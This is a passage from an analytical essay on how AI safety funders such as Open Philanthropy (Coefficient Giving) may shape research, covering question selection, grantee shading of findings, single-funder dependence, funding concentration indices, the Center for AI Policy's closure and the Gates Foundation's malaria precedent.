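Open Philanthropy therefore did not pay only for bad news. Of these five areas, however, it was especially eager to fund only one, the estimation of rare misbehaviour. It set a high bar for conceptual research, which comes closest to addressing how large the risk is. Staff may have had a good reason. They wrote that it is extremely hard to reason well about such risks, and weak conceptual work is easy to produce and hard to judge. The high bar would also have kept out weak arguments that the danger is larger than people think.

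In several of the favoured areas, it is easier to show that a model can fail than that it is safe, whatever the funder prefers. Finding one input that makes a model ignore its safety training proves that such inputs exist, but trying 1,000 random inputs and finding none shows only that the true rate is probably below about 0.3%. (With no failures in *n* independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*.) At a rate of 0.3%, a model that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. Searches that find no failures are also harder to publish. A funder that pays for many searches will therefore collect striking proofs of danger and, at best, weak evidence of safety.

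The asymmetry matters less when researchers look for problems in order to fix them, as an engineer does when she tests a bridge for cracks. It matters more when readers treat a collection of demonstrations as a measure of how dangerous AI is. The reader in the ten-considerations example makes this mistake when she adds up the studies as if someone had chosen them to represent the whole question.

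The 21 areas don't cover how often tests for deception raise false alarms, how often developers catch dangerous flaws before release, or how well ordinary institutions such as courts, insurers and security teams would contain a misbehaving system. Answers to these questions could lower estimates of the risk. An applicant could probably have fitted the first question into the area on tests for hidden dangerous behaviour, and the funder may have paid for some of this work elsewhere. The areas also omit questions that could raise estimates, such as how reckless companies become under commercial pressure. An outsider can't add up the missing considerations, as the formula requires, without knowing how much weight each deserves.

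### Who fills the gaps

In his 2024 post, Muehlhauser defended Open Philanthropy by arguing that no funder can do everything. He wrote that his team often turned down work it considered good because someone else was better placed to fund it. The team also advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and in the year before the post it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures. Some of that money went to organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

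This is a convincing defence of any one funder. A foundation with money for five studies out of ten has to leave five out, and the literature will be balanced if others pay for them. But whether funders choose different questions matters more than how many funders there are. In the example, a second funder that picked two of the five missing considerations at random would reduce the reader's error from 3 to 1.8 on average. If it instead shared the first funder's preferences and paid for the one remaining consideration that raises the risk, the error would grow to 4.

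Other donors can fill a gap only if they know about it. After the 2024 withdrawal, commenters pointed out that nobody had published a list of the abandoned areas, which made it hard for small donors and new organisations to respond. Moskovitz said he was withholding details because critics used them in attacks. That may have spared him some arguments, but it made others less likely to step in as he hoped they would.

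The donors who might step in are also small by comparison. The Long-Term Future Fund saw part of its role as giving grantees an independent source of money and backing "weirder" projects. By its own estimate, $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work, and Manifund's tally lists little more than $1 million for the fund in 2025. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the other donors Open Philanthropy advised declined most of its recommendations. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team, but neither published figures that would settle it.

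Muehlhauser's team had found few good projects in right-of-centre AI policy, and he said other donors already had millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, available for such work. Habryka disagreed. He knew of one or two such projects that had found money, and he thought Open Philanthropy had, on balance, slightly hindered them. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had judged those projects weak. No public tally shows what other donors spent on digital minds before Good Ventures returned, so outsiders can't tell whether the subject was underfunded.

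The evidence is weakest on the questions that most affect how large the risk is. The other large AI safety donors mostly share Coefficient Giving's concern, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's extra tracks paid for work on different worries more than for work on doubts about the risk. The people with the strongest motive to study reasons for reassurance work at AI companies, which have a commercial interest in the answer. Academics with public grants are more neutral, but they may not see the question as part of their field. If policymakers discount company research because of who paid for it, as many reasonably would, they may be left mostly with research on questions that cause funders chose.

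### What it costs to change what scientists study

The power a funder gains by choosing questions depends on how easily researchers will switch to the ones it prefers. The economist Kyle Myers studied this at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH pays for many projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues targeted calls, which set aside a few million dollars for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours.

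In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) compared scientists whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of winning funding differed because of unrelated budget constraints at the NIH. This is close to the near-miss comparison described earlier. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years.

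Myers then estimated how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction, using the amount of money in each competition, the similarity between each scientist's past work and the call, and whether the scientist applied. If scientists ignore a well-funded call because it is far from their usual work, he can infer how much money it would take to move them. He found that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, a common shift in his data. The calls he studied offered $2–3 million for an entire topic.

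The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as large an effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile. More money also attracted more applicants, but it had much less effect than similarity.

The size of the estimate depends on how one defines a change. In the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers reported that a shift of one standard deviation required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. He called that shift "qualitatively small". His view of whether targeting is worthwhile also changed. In 2018 he found the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research quite similar. In the published paper, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), he suggests that targeted calls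 may more than repay their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists.

If it cost as much to redirect AI researchers as it does biomedical scientists, the $40 million in the 2025 technical call would have paid for about ten people to change direction by 30%. The largest grant described in the 2026 governance call, $2 million a year for two years, would just have covered one. Calls of this size would then mostly attract people who already worked on the listed topics. Choosing questions would be a lot like choosing grantees, since a funder that wanted studies of deception would end up paying people who already studied it.

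Getting AI researchers to change topics probably takes less money than getting biomedical scientists to. A biomedical scientist may have a laboratory, trained staff and years of experience with one disease, while someone who tests language models can often start a new project with a computer and some paid access to a model. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had barely thought about its topics, and reported that many researchers had switched to safety work and done it well. It did not say how many, or what the switch had cost.

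Newcomers should be the cheapest researchers to draw to a funder's questions, because they have no earlier line of work to give up. But once they have settled on those questions, Myers's estimate suggests that moving them later could be expensive. In his data, scientists drifted back to their own subjects once a grant's effect wore off, but a newcomer's own subject would be the one the funder had chosen. The field could therefore keep its early mix of questions for years, even after its funders decide to pay for others.

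## Shaping work to win the next grant

The biomedical scientists Myers studied moved toward a funder's subject because a call for proposals named it. Grantees can also move without a call. A researcher guesses what the funder would like and judges how much she needs its next grant, which depends mainly on whether anyone else would pay her. Then she changes something to fit, such as the topic she proposes, the wording of her conclusions, or which results she puts first or leaves out.

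### A model of shading

A simple formula shows how the steps combine. It is an illustration, not an estimate of how anyone behaves. Let *x* be the researcher's honest estimate of some risk, *g* her guess at the funder's view, and λ the weight she puts on pleasing the funder compared with being accurate. She publishes the figure *r* that makes this total as small as possible:

$$(r - x)^2 + \lambda (r - g)^2$$

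The first term is her discomfort at departing from what she believes, and the second is the price she expects to pay for disagreeing with the funder. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r = \frac{x + \lambda g}{1 + \lambda}$$

If her honest estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 5%, she thinks the funder's is 20%, and her λ is 0.25, she will publish 8%, a fifth of the way toward the funder's estimate. With a λ of 1, she would publish 12.5%, which is halfway.

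Renewal pressure acts on researchers who disagree with the funder, because those who already agree have no reason to shade their estimates. In the field of 1,000 researchers, where half put the risk at 2% and half at 20%, a doubter who thinks the funder's estimate is 20% would publish 5.6%, while the worried researchers would still publish 20%. The gap between the two groups would shrink from 18 points to 14.4, and readers would see more agreement than exists. If a funder has already selected researchers who agree with it, renewal pressure has little further effect.

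Because *g* is only a guess, researchers may shade their estimates in a direction the funder doesn't want. A researcher who puts the risk at 20% may assume that a foundation wary of publicity likes moderate numbers, set *g* at 5%, and publish 17%. If the foundation's staff actually put the risk at 30%, she has moved away from them. Wrong guesses partly cancel out when they differ. If everyone's honest estimate is 5%, and half think the funder is at 20% while the other half think it is at zero, they will publish 8% and 4%, for an average of 6%. If they have all heard the same rumour, their estimates will all shift in the same direction.

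The formula also describes someone who isn't trying to please anybody, but who thinks the foundation's staff are well informed and gives their estimate a quarter of the weight she gives her own. She too will move from 5% to 8%, but she will believe the new figure. This kind of deference does occur. In the comments on Good Ventures' 2024 announcement that it was leaving some topics, one person had heard from people who treated Open Philanthropy's division of its budget as a judgment of what matters, and assumed they should divide their own time or money the same way. Deference can tilt a field without anyone being afraid. One way to tell deference from shading is to compare what people say under their own names with what they say anonymously. A researcher who defers will say 8% both times, while one who is shading should say 5% when nobody can identify her.

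A researcher can change topics without being dishonest. Suppose she values one study at 10 and another at 7, but thinks the first has a one-in-five chance of funding and the second a three-in-five chance. The first is worth 2 to her on average and the second 4.2, so she proposes the second. Leaving out an awkward result is harder to justify, and publishing a number she doesn't believe is harder still. Pressure is therefore likely to affect topics most and findings least.

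### What Open Philanthropy admitted

The best evidence of pressure comes from the funder. In published guidance for its programme officers, the staff who find and manage grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that potential grantees often fear that criticising it could jeopardise their funding. It got little pushback by default, and worried that it was making mistakes others could see but didn't want to mention.

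It also described how grantees would occasionally respond to a staff suggestion with a major proposal, or change existing plans to do more of the suggested activity, even if they knew the subject better and had good reasons to think the activity was a bad idea. Staff who expressed casual interest in a project could later find that someone had put a great deal of planning into it.

This is an unflattering admission from the party best placed to see such proposals. But the guidance covered all of Open Philanthropy's fields, not just AI, and "occasionally" is its only indication of how often this happened. It described distortion in what grantees planned to do and reported no cases of grantees changing their results.

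To get more criticism, Open Philanthropy encouraged its officers to:

- build trusting relationships with leaders in each field;
- volunteer their own mistakes, and ask what a grantee would say when complaining about the funder by the water cooler;
- make some tangible change in response to criticism where possible, so that critics feel rewarded;
- seek out other funders, habitually blunt people, and people too powerful to care what the funder thinks;
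- send grantees a periodic survey that allows or requires anonymity.

To avoid distorting grantees' plans, officers were to say when a remark was off the cuff and that they would defer to the grantee's judgement. They needed approval from the people who decide on grants before expressing "strong interest". If they couldn't say how interested they were, they were to explain why instead of being vague.

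The anonymous survey is probably the most useful of these measures, because a grantee loses nothing by answering honestly if the funder can't trace the answer. The disclaimers work only if the grantee believes them, and someone who badly needs the money has reason to suspect that "I'd defer to your judgment" is just politeness. Open Philanthropy also wanted officers to be open about renewal criteria, including its preferences for how organisations go about their work. That should stop people from shading in the wrong direction, because it makes *g* accurate, but it also gives anyone with a high λ a clearer target. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure it had found the right approach.

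One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy give a prize to the grantees who most changed its mind on something important, and publish the winners to show new applicants that candour was rewarded. In the model, this would make disagreement profitable. Open Philanthropy replied that such rewards could take a fair amount of work to get right, and that it was often looking for smaller comments on how its processes affected grantees. The reader had already noted that people might start producing criticism to win the prize.

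### Guessing at a funder that explains little

Grantees have to guess more when a funder gives few reasons for its decisions. According to one critic's account on LessWrong, Open Philanthropy in most cases wasn't open about why it made or refused grants, often not even with the grantees. The critic had fallen back on a sense of "fashion" to predict who would get money and how much.

Oliver Habryka has described learning a funder's wishes in a similar way. For years he worked on schemes to bring more donors into the field, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a programme called Lightspeed Grants. He said that Open Philanthropy discouraged both, and that he had learned this mostly from "random conversations" with its staff and people close to them. After six months of delays, staff formally told him that they would fund only his work on the LessWrong forum. They had not yet asked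 what his other work would cost.

Habryka stopped working on Lightspeed largely because the money ended, so this isn't a case of shading work to win a grant. But it shows that a grantee can learn of a funder's preference in passing, long before any official decision. Dustin Moskovitz replied that he too wanted more funders and was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded Habryka from finding them.

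Moskovitz, wary of giving critics more material, told one commenter, "So I'll choose to be less legible instead." His reluctance is understandable, since he had already answered a great many questions in public. But a grantee who gets no explanation will still form a view of what the donor wants, and will have to base it on rumours and past grants.

The staff may have to guess as well. In a podcast accompanying Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka claimed that from about mid-2023 or early 2024 Moskovitz's concern for his reputation limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said projects had to be obviously safe for that reputation because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, and Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written response. A listener replied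 that Moskovitz also seemed to feel responsible for what his money paid for.

If Habryka was right, grantees must guess what the staff think the donor will accept, and each guess may include a safety margin. Suppose a donor would tolerate projects rated up to 10 for controversy. Cautious staff recommend nothing above 7, and cautious applicants, who have noticed this, propose nothing above 5. The donor then never sees projects rated between 5 and 10, though he would have accepted them.

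Grantees may also misjudge how much alarm a funder wants to hear. A grantee who toned down a warning to suit Luke Muehlhauser, for example, would have guessed wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky seems to think milder warnings owe a lot to what people can say "in polite company". Muehlhauser replied that he had himself believed since 2010 that superintelligence would probably kill or severely disempower everyone under anything close to current conditions, though he was less certain once he took other people's opinions into account. He attributed his disagreement with Yudkowsky mostly to how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technologies, and he wanted people who hold the starker view to argue it "loudly and repeatedly".

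### The chilling effect Moskovitz accepted

Moskovitz made a second admission in the 2024 discussion, after Habryka argued that Good Ventures' withdrawal from certain topics would discourage careful thinking well beyond them. He distinguished Open Philanthropy from its staff, many of whom, he said, agreed with Habryka and wanted to keep working with him. He trusted Habryka's reading of "their feelings and beliefs" more than his own, and on that basis wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended it and would try to mitigate it. The thread shows the comment as anonymous because he has since deleted his account, but his profile page listed it among his comments.

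"Their" refers to Open Philanthropy's staff, so Moskovitz was not conceding that grantees had gone quiet. He was also accepting a critic's impression that he couldn't easily check, because he didn't work out of the office. The admission still matters for grantees, because the staff decide which proposals to put forward. A programme officer who hesitates to raise an idea is under much the same pressure as a grantee who hesitates to propose one. Habryka offered to tell Moskovitz about other chilling effects as he noticed them, "in as much as that won't exacerbate them".

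### What criticism might cost

Habryka made a more specific accusation later in 2024, in the comments under Muehlhauser's post about what Open Philanthropy funds. He agreed that Open Philanthropy worked with people who were highly critical of it, but his "honest best guess" was that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could very much influence whether a grant went through. He thought criticising Open Philanthropy carried a much smaller risk. He also thought people needed to know this when deciding how open to be. Muehlhauser replied to a few of Habryka's other points but not to this accusation. Habryka named nobody who had lost a grant this way.

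The best-known account from researchers comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge. In 2021 they published *Democratising Risk*, a paper that criticised the field's dominant approach. In a forum post about writing it, they said they had lost friends and collaborators in disputes over whether to publish and whether funders linked to effective altruism would turn against them. Senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticised the movement's central figures could lose their funding, and mentioned Open Philanthropy as an example. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fear was justified. Because they published anyway, their case is better evidence that researchers feared losing funding than that this fear kept them silent.

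Pressure to keep quiet can come from people who control no money. One reader of the podcast transcript, commenting under *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, called Habryka's complaints "a self-indulgent whinge" and advised him to be discreet. The reader added that the interview could by itself explain why the funders weren't interested in his organisation. In the Good Ventures thread, an anonymous commenter passed on what Open Philanthropy's staff had supposedly been told, without naming any sources.

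Many people criticise these funders in public, including in the Good Ventures thread. One participant there wrote that he had heard a great deal of frustration with Open Philanthropy over the years, along with praise, and had spent considerable energy criticising it himself. However, public critics often have little funding left to lose. Open Philanthropy had already cut most of Habryka's programmes when he wrote his harshest comments. Another participant said that Habryka was the only person he had ever seen express disappointment with Moskovitz, which might mean that everyone else was content or that they were careful about what they said.

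Some critics also suspect that grantees hold back criticism of AI companies, particularly Anthropic, because of the funder's ties to them. Muehlhauser responded with a colleague's list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had publicly criticised leading AI companies, which he called a convenience sample. A commenter questioned some of the entries, and Muehlhauser agreed that two were mistakes, because Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, the publication the two people wrote for. The list shows that grantees can criticise AI companies openly, but not how many others decided against it.

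### Has anyone changed a finding?

There is good evidence that grantees stay silent about the funder, since the funder has reported it and researchers have described the fear behind it. The evidence that grantees have altered their findings about AI risk is much weaker. None of the critics has named a paper on AI risk whose author changed a result or an estimate to please a philanthropic funder, and no author has admitted doing so.

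The nearest cases concern topics and general opinion. Habryka wrote that he had the impression Open Philanthropy had pushed FAR.AI to do more to bring new people into the field and less of the intellectual work that FAR.AI considered important. This concerns what FAR.AI worked on, not what it found.

The other case is a dispute on LessWrong about AI timelines. Open Philanthropy had published an influential forecast of when transformative AI might arrive, based on comparing the computing power it would need with that of biological brains. The commenter who wrote about fashion argued that a powerful funder can get conformity without punishing anyone over a particular forecast, just as people will praise a dictator's clothes without being asked. Another participant, writing from experience in 2022, was sceptical that Open Philanthropy had controlled opinion on timelines in the movement. Neither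 named a researcher whose published timeline had changed for this reason. Even if many people adopted the forecast, they may have been deferring to the best analysis then available.

The absence of a confession is only weak evidence that grantees don't shade their findings. Suppose 10 of 200 grantees have shaded a finding, and each has a 2% chance of ever admitting it in public. The chance of even one confession is then about 18%, so we should expect none. If 100 of the 200 had shaded their findings, the chance would be about 87%. The lack of confessions is therefore some evidence against widespread shading, but hardly any against occasional shading. This argument depends on the 2% figure, which is invented, and on people knowing when they are shading. Someone who describes a 12% failure rate as "alarming" instead of "modest" may think she is only choosing the better word.

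### Interviews in journalism and nuclear policy

Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright studied nonprofit news organisations that cover international affairs with money from foundations. In *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), which draws on more than 70 interviews, they reported that foundations did not try to influence the content of stories directly. But the money still led journalists to do more non-editorial work and to produce longer pieces, outside the main news agenda, in a few subject areas that foundations cared about. This is the closest parallel to AI safety, because these foundations are also cause funders. The result matches the order the model predicts, with a clear effect on topics and little sign of one on findings.

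For *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas examined the funding of think tanks that analyse nuclear weapons policy and interviewed grant managers and current and former employees. Funding from organisations with a stake in nuclear policy was common, and interviewees described effects on their intellectual freedom, including self-censorship. Many of those funders were governments and arms companies, whose interest in the conclusions is much more obvious than Coefficient Giving's. The study shows how policy analysts can behave when they know what a funder wants to hear, but not that AI safety grantees behave the same way.

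Both studies rely on what people chose to tell interviewers, so neither can show how often a conclusion changed. Interviewees may hide their own compromises or blame a funder for a decision that an editor or director made for other reasons. A survey of AI safety grantees would have the same weakness, though anonymity would reduce it. Open Philanthropy's guidance shows that it already had a suitable tool, its periodic grantee survey. Open Philanthropy could ask grantees whether they had changed a topic, softened a sentence or left out a result with the next grant in mind, and which way they thought the funder wanted them to lean. It could also ask for their private estimates of the risk and compare these with what the same group says in public.

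## Depending on one funder for a career

How much a researcher will change her work to keep a grant depends partly on what other income she could find. Single-source dependence, the lack of any comparable income, strengthens two of the other mechanisms but does not tilt research by itself. If a foundation chose grantees at random, let them study what they liked and renewed every grant, a field funded entirely by that foundation would have no reason to reach different conclusions from a field with several funders.

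Depending on one funder for a career strengthens renewal pressure because the researcher has more to lose. Suppose she earns $120,000 a year from a grant. If another funder would pay her $110,000 for the same work, losing the grant costs her $10,000 a year. If her best alternative is a $50,000 job in another field, losing it costs her $70,000 a year. In the shading formula, the larger loss would raise λ, the weight she puts on pleasing the funder.

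Dependence on one funder also makes its selection more final. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, half are worried about AI and half are doubtful, and one funder renews 90% of the worried ones and 70% of the doubters each time their grants run out. If nobody else funds the researchers it drops and they leave, about 36 worried researchers and 17 doubters remain after three renewals, so the doubters' share falls from half to about a third. If other funders supported half of those dropped each time, the doubters would still make up about 42%. If they supported everyone dropped, the balance would not change, even though the first funder made the same decisions.

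### A career paid for by the same money

Someone who wants to work on AI safety could take an introductory course, win a fellowship, get a small first grant, join a research group and stay for as long as the group has money. Coefficient Giving's money can reach her at each of these stages.

| Stage | Example | Coefficient Giving's part |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | BlueDot Impact | A major funder of the organisation |
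| Fellowship | MATS | An early funder of the programme |
| Small first grant | BlueDot's grants to new projects | Pays indirectly, through BlueDot |
| Job in a research group | Redwood Research | Gave it $36 million in 2025 |
| Renewal of the group's grant | Any direct grantee | Its staff decide |

The path is possible, but nobody has published how many people follow it. The foundation also has less say over who gets in than the table might suggest, because BlueDot, MATS and Redwood pick their own students, fellows and employees. A junior researcher at Redwood has to satisfy her director, who has to satisfy the foundation, so any pressure from the funder would reach her through the director.

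The stages could still add up to strong selection if the people who run them have similar tastes. If each of the five stages favoured a worried person over an equally able doubter by only 1.2 to 1, the worried person would be about 2.5 times as likely to get through all of them, though no single organisation would look biased.

Groups that receive grants also become entry points to the field. FAR.AI plans to use its new funding to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, train at least 20 fellows a year and run more workshops. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* says that a diverse funding base helps the organization offer long-term positions and keep its research independent. This claim comes from a grantee's announcement thanking its funders, but a group with five supporters does risk less by displeasing one of them.

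### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of everyone in it:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is funder *i*'s share of the money. The index is 1 if one funder supplies everything and 0.1 if ten funders supply equal amounts. Its inverse, 1/*H*, is the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same index.

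Based on the funder table, the index was about 0.54 for 2025 and will be about 0.33 for 2026 if spending meets expectations. Those values are equivalent to having about 1.9 equal-sized funders in 2025 and three in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share accounts for most of the index in both years. In 2025 its 72% share contributed 0.52, and all the other funders together contributed 0.02. The expected drop is a real change, but the 2026 value would still be above 0.18, the threshold American competition authorities set in 2023 for a "highly concentrated" market. The 2025 figure may be a little too high, because the table has no amount for the Astralis Foundation that year.

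The index treats every organisation as a separate source, although some share donors or advisers. If Coefficient Giving and Longview always backed the same people, applicants would in effect face one funder instead of the two in the table, and the index would be about 0.45.

An index for the whole field can also understate the funding concentration an individual researcher faces. If two equal funders paid for everything, but one supported only technical work and the other only policy, the field's index would be 0.5 and every researcher's would be 1.

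However, the index leaves out jobs at AI companies, university posts and government money, such as the grants that the UK's AI Security Institute gives to outside researchers, so its figures greatly overstate some people's dependence. An engineer who tests models for deception could probably get a well-paid job at an AI company, although her employer would have a commercial interest in what she publishes. A professor keeps her salary without a grant, but may need one to pay students or buy computing time. Someone who forecasts AI timelines or writes about how a catastrophe might unfold has fewer options. Dependence is therefore likely to be greatest in the work that relies most on personal judgement, which is also where choosing researchers by their beliefs has the most effect.

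The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, would be hard to replace if it left. In 2025 it gave $409 million and all the other funders in the table gave $157 million, so the others could have replaced only 38% of its giving even if they had dropped all their own grantees. In 2026 the others expect to give $852 million. If they could spare a tenth of that, they would replace less than 9% of the $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving. One dropped grantee might find another funder, but hundreds dropped at once would compete for the same few openings. A commenter on Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal compared it to a mass layoff, which is harder on each worker than losing a job alone.

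### The 2024 exchange on funder diversity

Alexander Berger drew the same lesson when he announced that withdrawal in June 2024. He wrote that relying so heavily on one funder, especially in work on global catastrophic risks, "represents a structural risk", and he apologised to the grantees who had unexpectedly lost support. He argued that more donors would make the field more stable, partly because Good Ventures would no longer have to spend so much time and energy on being the main donor.

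Oliver Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy was largely responsible for the concentration, since it had discouraged his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Another commenter found this odd because Jaan Tallinn already wanted to give his money away through these schemes, which made him the natural person to pay for them, and money from Open Philanthropy would not have made them more independent. Habryka answered that he had asked only for development and running costs, and that Lightspeed was meant to attract donors beyond Tallinn. He conceded that leaving Tallinn to pay these costs was "not a crazy decision", but thought Open Philanthropy's discouragement had done more harm than its refusal to fund them.

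This remains an accusation from someone whose funding Open Philanthropy had cut. Moskovitz did not confirm it, but he accepted much of the responsibility for the time and energy lost. He said he had not worried sooner because Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had become a second very large donor, and "it felt like plurality was happening". The protection of having a second large funder ended when FTX collapsed in 2022 and the money disappeared.

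Others blamed the wider movement. One commenter said that leading effective altruists had relied on only two funders and discouraged people from "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate. He regretted having done so himself. Another pointed out that nonprofits usually receive only what their work costs, while growing businesses may spend 20–60% of their costs on sales and marketing. A nonprofit without money for fundraising will tend to stay with the funder it has.

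Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed about the remedy. Moskovitz wanted other donors to give through Open Philanthropy. He said his apparent power came from the lack of other money, not from formal control, and he offered to leave the board. Habryka thought the staff would still consider Moskovitz's preferences when advising other donors. He recommended that any new donor with more than about $200 million hire some of them away and set up a separate organisation. Since then, Coefficient Giving has mostly followed Moskovitz's approach. It advises dozens of other AI safety funders, and he and Tuna still hold half the board seats.

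### How the Center for AI Policy lost its funding

Having many possible funders does not guarantee steady funding, as the Center for AI Policy shows. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Washington advocacy group, which wanted Congress to require safety audits of the most advanced AI models. In a May 2025 appeal for donations, he wrote that raising money had been easy the year before, when several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. He hired a team of ten that cost about $1.6 million a year. In 2025 the group's funding fell by more than half.

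He listed eight funders who had turned him down: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang, who founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. By his account, none offered a specific criticism of the work. They said they had better uses for the money, that politics no longer seemed an effective route, or that they had heard from third parties that the group was not a good investment. He had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. Even if the Survival and Flourishing Fund approved another grant, the money would probably not arrive until September or October.

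The appeal failed. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77* described staff finishing projects in their last normal week, and Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the group had shut down for lack of funding.

The funders may have been right to reject the group. A former employee wrote that it had hired too quickly, put people in the wrong roles and lost two founding members in a disagreement over direction. People who knew the funders told him that these failings explained the refusals more than any dislike of advocacy did, which led him to give the group's mistakes more weight. He knew of no funder that had rejected it without at least a brief evaluation. Some forum commenters suspected that funders with ties to AI companies were reluctant to pay for efforts to restrain those companies. One of them said he wasn't confident of this and noted that Tallinn,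 an early investor in Anthropic, had supported the group.

The reference to third parties is the most relevant detail for other grantees. Suppose each of eight funders has a 30% chance of supporting an applicant. If they decide independently, all eight will refuse about 6% of the time. If they all adopt the same opinion from the same few people, the chance is 70%. The true figure for a small field must lie in between. When funders share opinions, a bad reputation can end a project that never depended on a single funder, and a researcher who knows this may avoid annoying anyone influential. The group's leaders believed in the danger at least as strongly as the people who turned them down, though, so the group did not close out of doubt about the danger.

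### Malaria research and the Gates Foundation

The closest precedent for this concentration is in malaria research. In the late 1990s the world spent as little as $84 million a year on it. Between 2000 and early 2008 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation added about $1.2 billion. Late in 2007 Arata Kochi, who ran the World Health Organization's malaria programme, complained about the foundation's influence in a memo to his director general (McNeil, 2008, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*, *New York Times*).

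Kochi acknowledged that the money was crucial but warned of "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences". He wrote that many leading malaria scientists now belonged to a "cartel" whose members had linked funding and an interest in protecting one another's work. This was making it harder to get an independent review of a research proposal. The foundation also pressed for the results it had paid for to become WHO policy. Kochi did not accuse anyone of falsifying data. Independent review could also become harder to get in AI safety, where funders ask current grantees for advice about the field.

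Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, replied that the foundation did not second-guess scientists or "hold captive" those it funded, and that it encouraged outside review. WHO's spokeswoman called the memo the view of one department. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert in Ottawa, thought Kochi was "dead right" and said that Gates-financed policy groups suffered from groupthink. But he attributed this to scientists' fear of the foundation's malaria chief, Regina Rabinovich, not of the foundation itself. Yamada called Attaran's description of her "unfortunate and inaccurate".

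More direct evidence of caution among grantees came a few months later. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates had called for the eradication of malaria, which many specialists thought unrealistic. WWARN's *Eradicate Malaria?*, a reprinted news report from March 2008, describes the head of a Gates-financed organisation joking to a small audience, "Go along with it if you want to get funded". He later asked the reporter not to quote him and repeatedly said that eradication was his organisation's goal. Rabinovich denied that grants depended on agreeing with the Gateses' public statements. As in the shading model, the organisation's head acted on his guess about the funder, whether or not it was correct.

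Kochi's main example was IPTi, a treatment in which infants receive an antimalarial drug at their routine vaccinations. D'Souza and Parkhurst (2018), in *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough*, reconstructed the dispute from documents and 29 interviews. A first trial, published in 2001, found that IPTi cut malaria episodes by 59%. The foundation then funded a consortium of researchers who planned to have enough evidence for a policy recommendation by the end of 2005. A WHO expert group endorsed the treatment in 2006, but early the next year new trials reported severe side effects, and WHO postponed its decision so the group could reconsider. In mid-2007 the foundation tried to speed up the process by commissioning a separate review from the US Institute of Medicine, which several interviewees found at least irritating. The WHO group withdrew its endorsement that October and finally backed IPTi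 in 2009. Across all the trials, the treatment cut malaria episodes by an average of 30%.

This record supports Kochi's view on policy pressure but not the idea that money changed findings. The foundation paid for the trials, yet the later ones reported side effects and weaker benefits that delayed the recommendation. The foundation also paid for studies of a similar treatment for older children, and the experts agreed after one formal meeting. Those researchers had not formed a consortium with a policy goal, and their results were stronger and more consistent. In both cases, a body outside the foundation had the authority to wait for better evidence. AI risk research has no equally established international body with that authority.

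Money did change which questions researchers studied. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* summarises a report that the foundation came to emphasise vaccines that would stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria without protecting the people vaccinated. The relapsing form common in Asia and South America also got more attention. Both priorities make more sense for eradicating malaria than for preventing the most deaths soon.

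Later assessments mostly agree about the Gates Foundation's influence on priorities but disagree about whether it did harm. The Lancet's *What has the Gates Foundation done for global health?* (2009) answered "a great deal, but..." and credited the foundation with bringing new energy to the field. Other articles in the same issue argued that too much money went to high-risk research and too little directly to institutions in poor countries. Researchers who held large malaria grants from the foundation objected in a reply, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, that the critics had ignored money that main grantees passed on to others. They disclosed their grants and may well have been right, but readers could not tell how freely they would have written if they had agreed with the critics.

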